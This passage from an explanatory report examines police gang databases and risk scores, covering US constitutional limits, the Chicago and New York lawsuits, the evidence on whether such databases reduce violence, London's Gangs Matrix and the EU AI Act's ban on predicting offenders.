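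The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether police can stop someone because of a risk score. A score like Chicago's would be hard to defend as the only reason for a stop. The highest scorers had about a one-in-three chance of being involved in a shooting, including as a victim, within 18 months, but the score did not point to any offence on the day an officer met them. A one-in-three chance that a man has an illegal gun in his pocket, by contrast, would probably justify a brief stop.

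These limits protect people less than they seem to, because officers can often find another lawful reason for a stop. The Supreme Court generally allows officers to stop or even arrest someone for a minor offence they witness, whatever their real interest. But officers may not prolong a traffic stop to investigate a hunch. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), an officer finished writing a warning and then held the driver for another seven or eight minutes so that a dog could sniff the car. The court ruled that this required reasonable suspicion of another crime. By that rule, an officer who has dealt with a missing seat belt cannot keep the passenger for an hour to ask about a gang.

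### Association, race and fair procedure

People who object to the label itself have to rely on other rights, and each has a large gap.

The First Amendment protects membership of a group. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the government may not penalise someone because other members were violent, unless the group had unlawful aims and the person specifically intended to further them. But in *Dallas v. Stanglin* (1989) the court declined to recognise a general right of "social association", so teenagers who spend time together on a corner have a weaker claim than members of a political organisation. Someone who has stopped posting or writing songs because police might misread their words has a stronger claim than those teenagers, because posts and songs are speech.

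Equal protection forbids the government to discriminate by race, but since *Washington v. Davis* (1976) plaintiffs have had to prove that officials intended to discriminate. A list that is 98 per cent Black and Latino does not prove intent by itself. Under New York City's law on biased policing, plaintiffs can challenge a police practice that falls more heavily on one racial group without having to prove intent. The police can defend the practice by showing that it significantly advances an important law-enforcement goal, so evidence on whether a gang database prevents violence could decide such a claim.

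Due process protects liberty and property, and reputation alone counts as neither. In the leading case, *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled against a Kentucky man whom a police flyer had named as an active shoplifter, though no court had convicted him. Luis Pedrote-Salinas's claim in Chicago failed for the same reason.

The result changes when the gang label itself restricts someone. In *Vasquez v. Rackauckas* (2013), prosecutors in Orange County, California, sought a court order against alleged gang members, dropped from the case those who turned up to defend themselves, and then served the order on them anyway. The order limited where they could go and whom they could meet. A federal appeals court held that they should first have had a chance to contest the allegation that they were gang members.

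Legislators can require a chance to contest a gang-database listing even where the Constitution does not. In California, if police refuse to remove someone from the shared CalGang database, that person can go to court, where the police must justify the listing with clear and convincing evidence.

### How the Chicago class action ended

Four men and several community groups sued Chicago over its gang database in June 2018, arguing that it violated due process, equal protection and the Fourth Amendment. In September, the city asked the court to dismiss the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chicagoans for an End to the Gang Database v. Chicago*, both sides asked Judge Andrea Wood to pause the lawsuit in April 2019, after the inspector general had published his review and police had drafted a new policy.

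The pause lasted more than a year. In August 2020 the two sides told Wood they had agreed to end the case, and the city filed a list of steps for its planned replacement system. Police would lose access to the old database, users of the new one would see warnings about possible errors, outside users would have to agree not to pass the information on, and the system would have a yearly review. The city said none of this was a settlement or binding.

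The plaintiffs withdrew in September 2020, saying they did not endorse the city's plan and wanted to concentrate on abolishing the database. Wood dismissed the individuals' claims with prejudice, which means they cannot bring them again, but left the organisations free to sue. No judge decided whether Chicago's database was constitutional. The lawsuit put pressure on the city, but the civilian commission stopped the database's replacement three years later.

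### The New York lawsuit

The Legal Aid Society's *Amended Complaint* (2020) alleged that New York police officers ran people through the gang database and other systems without any reason to suspect them individually. On 30 April 2025, three Black men sued the city and three police officials over the database itself. All three say they have never belonged to a gang.

The account below is theirs, as Cogan (2025) summarised it in *Memorandum Decision and Order*. Brian Cogan, the federal judge in Brooklyn who has the case, had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true.

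The man he calls Adam Anderson has been on the list since at least 2015. In September 2023 police arrested him for jaywalking and held him for about five hours, during which gang detectives questioned him about other matters. The charge did not stand. Officers he has never met greet him by name and call him a gang member. Anderson, a musician, now avoids subjects in his songs that police might connect with gangs.

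Bryan Bradley learned in 2019 that police had labelled him a gang member, when a relative saw his picture on a bulletin board outside a police station among the members of a supposed "Harbor Gang". He moved to North Carolina, then came back after his father died in 2023. The police have since changed his status to inactive, but he says they still stop him nearly every time he drives his cousin to the ferry. In June 2024 he pulled over to let a patrol car pass. Officers said he had not signalled, arrested him, took the car and left his newborn daughter and her mother on the pavement.

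Chris Cooper believes police added him to the database when they accused him of attempted murder. He spent two years on Rikers Island before his acquittal. In 2017 officers searched a car he was riding in, found him in the database and then searched his pockets but not the driver's. They found a pocketknife and held him for twelve hours. The weapon charge later failed.

The city called the case "highly speculative" and argued that it assumed nobody on the list was in a gang (Lowrey, 2025, *NYPD Urges Dismissal Of Racial Bias Suit Over Gang List*). Cogan rejected that argument on 29 December 2025. He wrote that the city's lawyers seemed to think "criminals' rights cannot be violated" and that "they're obviously wrong." A gang member can also be unlawfully detained, so the men do not have to show that every entry is false.

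The central issue was whether the plaintiffs could seek a court order against future police conduct. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could not seek such an order because he could not show that he was likely to be choked again. Cogan distinguished that case because Lyons described one incident, while Anderson and Bradley described repeated stops and attributed them to a continuing police practice. They also said officers had stopped them for things like spitting into a bin, so obeying the law would not protect them. Cogan doubted that Cooper, who was stopped twice in 2017, could show the same danger, but only one plaintiff needed to show it.

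All nine claims therefore went forward. They cover free speech and association, equal protection, due process, unreasonable detention, the matching parts of the New York constitution, and the city's biased-policing law. Cogan removed the three officials only because suing them in their official roles duplicated the claim against the city.

The ruling shows less about the strength of these claims than the headlines implied. The city's motion mostly attacked procedure: whether the men faced future harm, had given the city proper notice, and had pleaded individual claims. Cogan did not have to decide whether a secret police list can violate due process, the question on which Pedrote-Salinas lost in Chicago. He did not find that the database discriminates, or that it caused any of the stops. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers therefore overstated the decision in the Legal Aid Society's *Plaintiffs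 Defeat City's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) by saying it "affirms" that the database fuels harm rooted in racial discrimination.

Cogan also refused for the time being to let the men represent everyone on the list, because he first wanted to see police records about the men and the database. He refused to let them use pseudonyms, partly because the city needs to know who they are to check their claims. They filed the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* under their own names on 20 January 2026, and the case became *Rice v. City of New York*.

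According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Plantiffs 1-3 v. The City of New York*, Cogan ordered both sides in February to gather evidence on the class and the merits at the same time. In May he decided which of the men's criminal records would stay confidential. The case was still open in late October 2026.

### Reform or abolition in New York

Jessica Tisch, the police commissioner, defended the database before the City Council in May 2025. She testified that it helps police understand violence between crews and work out whom rivals might shoot next, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Defense of NYPD's criminal group database*. She said that it included all 27 alleged members of Tren de Aragua whom federal prosecutors had indicted that April, and that it had helped police quickly arrest several suspects after an assault on officers in Times Square. Tisch offered to work with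 the council on improvements but told it not to eliminate the database.

The figure of 27 out of 27 has the same weakness as Chicago's raid figures, since detectives may have added the suspects to the list during the investigation. The Times Square arrests are better evidence, because police could have learned who a suspect's friends were from an existing file, but Tisch did not explain what the entries contributed.

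She had made a similar claim a month earlier, when Manhattan prosecutors indicted 16 people over gang shootings. City & State's *Tisch touts NYPD gang database as NYC council considers shutting it down* later quoted an unnamed source saying that prosecutors had not used the database in that case, though the police might have. That would be expected, because the database provides investigative leads and is not admissible in court.

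Opponents of the list point first to its racial make-up. Speaking to the Amsterdam News, Obi Afriyie of the Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights group whose lawyers represent the men in the New York case, asked, "How do you reform a database that is 99% Black and Hispanic targeted?"

The database's racial makeup can be compared with that of the city's shooting victims as well as its population. Police figures have shown for years that more than nine in ten shooting victims are Black or Hispanic, so a list of people at the centre of street shootings would be disproportionately Black and Hispanic even if officers made no mistakes. But the plaintiffs allege that the database leaves out white groups, including the Proud Boys and Albanian and Russian criminal organisations. They also say police trained officers with pictures of gang signs and clothing in which every person was Black or Latino, including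 celebrities such as Serena Williams. If the city's records support these claims, they would provide evidence of how officers choose whom to look at, which the percentages alone cannot provide.

*NYC Council Introduction 460* (Intro.nyc, 2026) would abolish the database and forbid the city to set up a successor. Althea Stevens, a council member from the Bronx, introduced it on 29 January 2026. An earlier version would have cut off law-enforcement access and eventually erased the records. The new bill is sponsored by the public advocate and 26 of the 51 council members, a bare majority, but it has not left the public safety committee.

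Zohran Mamdani backed abolition in September 2025, while running for mayor. He complained that ordinary parts of being young in New York, such as photographs on social media and late nights out, had become "a mark of suspicion". On 6 April 2026, as mayor, he said that the police had made a number of reforms and that their results were part of an active discussion. S.T.O.P. (2026), which campaigns against police surveillance, accused him of backtracking on a pledge.

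Both positions have some support in the files. The reforms have removed thousands of entries, but they depend on police finding their own mistakes, because the department has refused to let people appeal.

### Do gang databases reduce violence?

Nobody has measured how many shootings New York's database prevents. At a 2024 council hearing, police officials called the tool essential but could not give a number. In *What happens when you erase a gang database?*, the Legal Defense Fund argues that research findings suggest gang databases do not reduce crime. The Fund represents a party in the New York dispute, so someone independent needs to test its conclusion.

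The city's shooting figures do not show whether the names police removed from the database were necessary. The NYC Mayor's Office (2026) reported 688 shooting incidents in 2025, the lowest number on record, and police cut thousands of names that year. But the database still held 13,304 people in April 2025, and the largest cut came in September, so it was nearly as big as before for most of the year.

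There is better evidence for some of the work that the database supports. Aaron Chalfin, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and two colleagues studied gang takedowns in New York's public housing and found that gun violence in and around the developments fell by about a third in the following year. Police would be right to cite this large effect. But the takedowns were mass arrests after long investigations that used wiretaps, informants and video, and the study cannot show whether detectives needed a citywide list of 16,000 people to carry them out.

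A 2018 review for the Mayor of London found that people offended less, and were victims less often, after police added them to the city's gang list. But police tend to list people after a violent spell, and such spells often end by themselves, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. The strongest study design so far is RAND's matched comparison in Chicago, which tested a risk list, not a gang database, and found no protection for the people on it.

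A city could get closer to an answer by using the database to send mediators or patrols after a random selection of shootings, then comparing how often retaliation followed those shootings and the others. This trial would test the use police describe most often without detaining anyone because of a label.

### London's Gangs Matrix

The Metropolitan Police set up the Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012, after the previous summer's riots. It listed people whom police and partner agencies had identified as gang members and rated each of them red, amber or green according to a violence score. Amnesty International reported in 2018 that the Matrix held 3,806 people and that 78 per cent of them were black, while black people made up 27 per cent of those whom police held responsible for serious youth violence. This comparison is more informative than one with London's population because serious youth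 violence is what the Matrix was meant to prevent.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, issued an enforcement notice that November. It found that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people the police had already removed from the Matrix, so officers went on monitoring them. The police also shared the data in bulk with outside bodies without proper safeguards.

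In 2017, a Newham council employee emailed an unredacted version of the list, with details of 203 people, to 44 recipients. Rival gang members later got photographs of it through Snapchat. The regulator fined the council £145,000. The regulator could not show that the leak had caused any particular attack, though some people on the list were victims of violence that year.

The regulator ordered changes but did not order the police to close the Matrix. Awate Suleiman, a musician who had struggled to find out whether he was on the list, sued together with the campaign group UNJUST UK, with help from the human rights organisation Liberty. In a settlement in November 2022, the police accepted that they had operated the Matrix unlawfully and breached the right to private life, and they agreed to remove more than a thousand low-risk people. The settlement was not a court judgment, but the police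 conceded much more than Chicago or New York has.

The police closed the Matrix in February 2024 and replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment, which ranks people by the violence in their police records instead of by gang membership. Nobody should now be listed because of a music video or a friend. But the records still come from the police, so a man whom officers suspect more readily than others may still rank higher. Amnesty has continued to object for that reason.

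### The European Union's ban on predicting offenders

The EU went further than any US federal law by banning one kind of crime prediction. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited the sale or use of an AI system that assesses the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their behaviour or movements.

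The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. For example, if a witness saw a man leave the scene of a shooting and a camera recorded his car there, the exemption covers software that helps detectives sort the evidence against him, but not software that picks him out beforehand because of his age, address and friends.

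The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They are not binding, since the EU's Court of Justice has final authority. One example they give of a forbidden system is police predicting terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Under the guidelines, place-based prediction is generally outside the ban, unless police use the result to profile particular people. Any human assessment should also be genuine, so an officer simply clicking "approve" should not make a forbidden score lawful.

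Police and their critics are likely to disagree about the word "solely". A department could add one past conviction to a model built on contacts and argue that it no longer relied only on profiling. The better reading is that a conviction for an old theft is not a fact linked to the shooting that the model forecasts, but the text is ambiguous and a court may decide otherwise. The Act classifies systems that escape the ban because they rely on more than profiling as high-risk, and will require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for them.

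The Act's ban also covers only forecasts that someone will commit a crime. A model that predicts who will be shot, like the one Heller and colleagues trained, would fall outside it, even if police used its output to decide whom to stop.

### Which rules would reach a model trained on posts and contacts?

If a police department trained a model to score each young person based on their posts, contacts and past gang labels, the responses described above would affect the model in very different ways.

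| Response | Effect on a gang label written by an officer | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | No stop on the label alone | No stop on the score alone, but police may still calculate it |
| Chicago's 2023 rule | The civilian commission must approve any policy on gang information | The same, if the model uses gang information |
| New York's abolition bill | Ends the database | Depends on whether the model counts as a successor |
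| Closure of London's Matrix | Ended that list | None |
| EU ban | None, unless an AI system makes the label | Forbidden if it forecasts crime solely from profiling |

The EU ban is the only one of the five that forbids the forecast itself, but a department could still try to design around it. If the model predicted "gang membership" rather than a crime, police could say that it was outside Article 5. That argument would be weak in countries where taking part in a criminal organisation is an offence, since the model would then be predicting a crime. Points systems like Boston's would avoid the ban more easily, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written by people, even though an officer who adds up points for photographs and friends can make the same mistake as a model.

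A few U.S. cities have regulated the forecasting tools themselves. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020 unless the city council approves a particular system, and Oakland followed. New York's POST Act requires police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, and the NYPD revised its gang database policy in February 2026 to comply with an amendment to the act. New Yorkers would learn from such a disclosure that a model existed, and a lawyer like those in the *Rice* case could then ask for its inputs, but the disclosure would not stop the police from using it.

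Police can also keep the data after a list or model is withdrawn. London closed the Matrix but kept Project Alpha, its programme for monitoring videos and posts, and Chicago's commission blocked a new database while the old labels stayed in arrest reports. Requiring police to delete a gang label when the evidence for it failed, and to tell every agency that had received a copy, would reduce the errors that could enter later models. The New York bill comes closest to this if it keeps the earlier version's provision for erasing the records, but it would bind only the city and could not remove entries already in a federal file.
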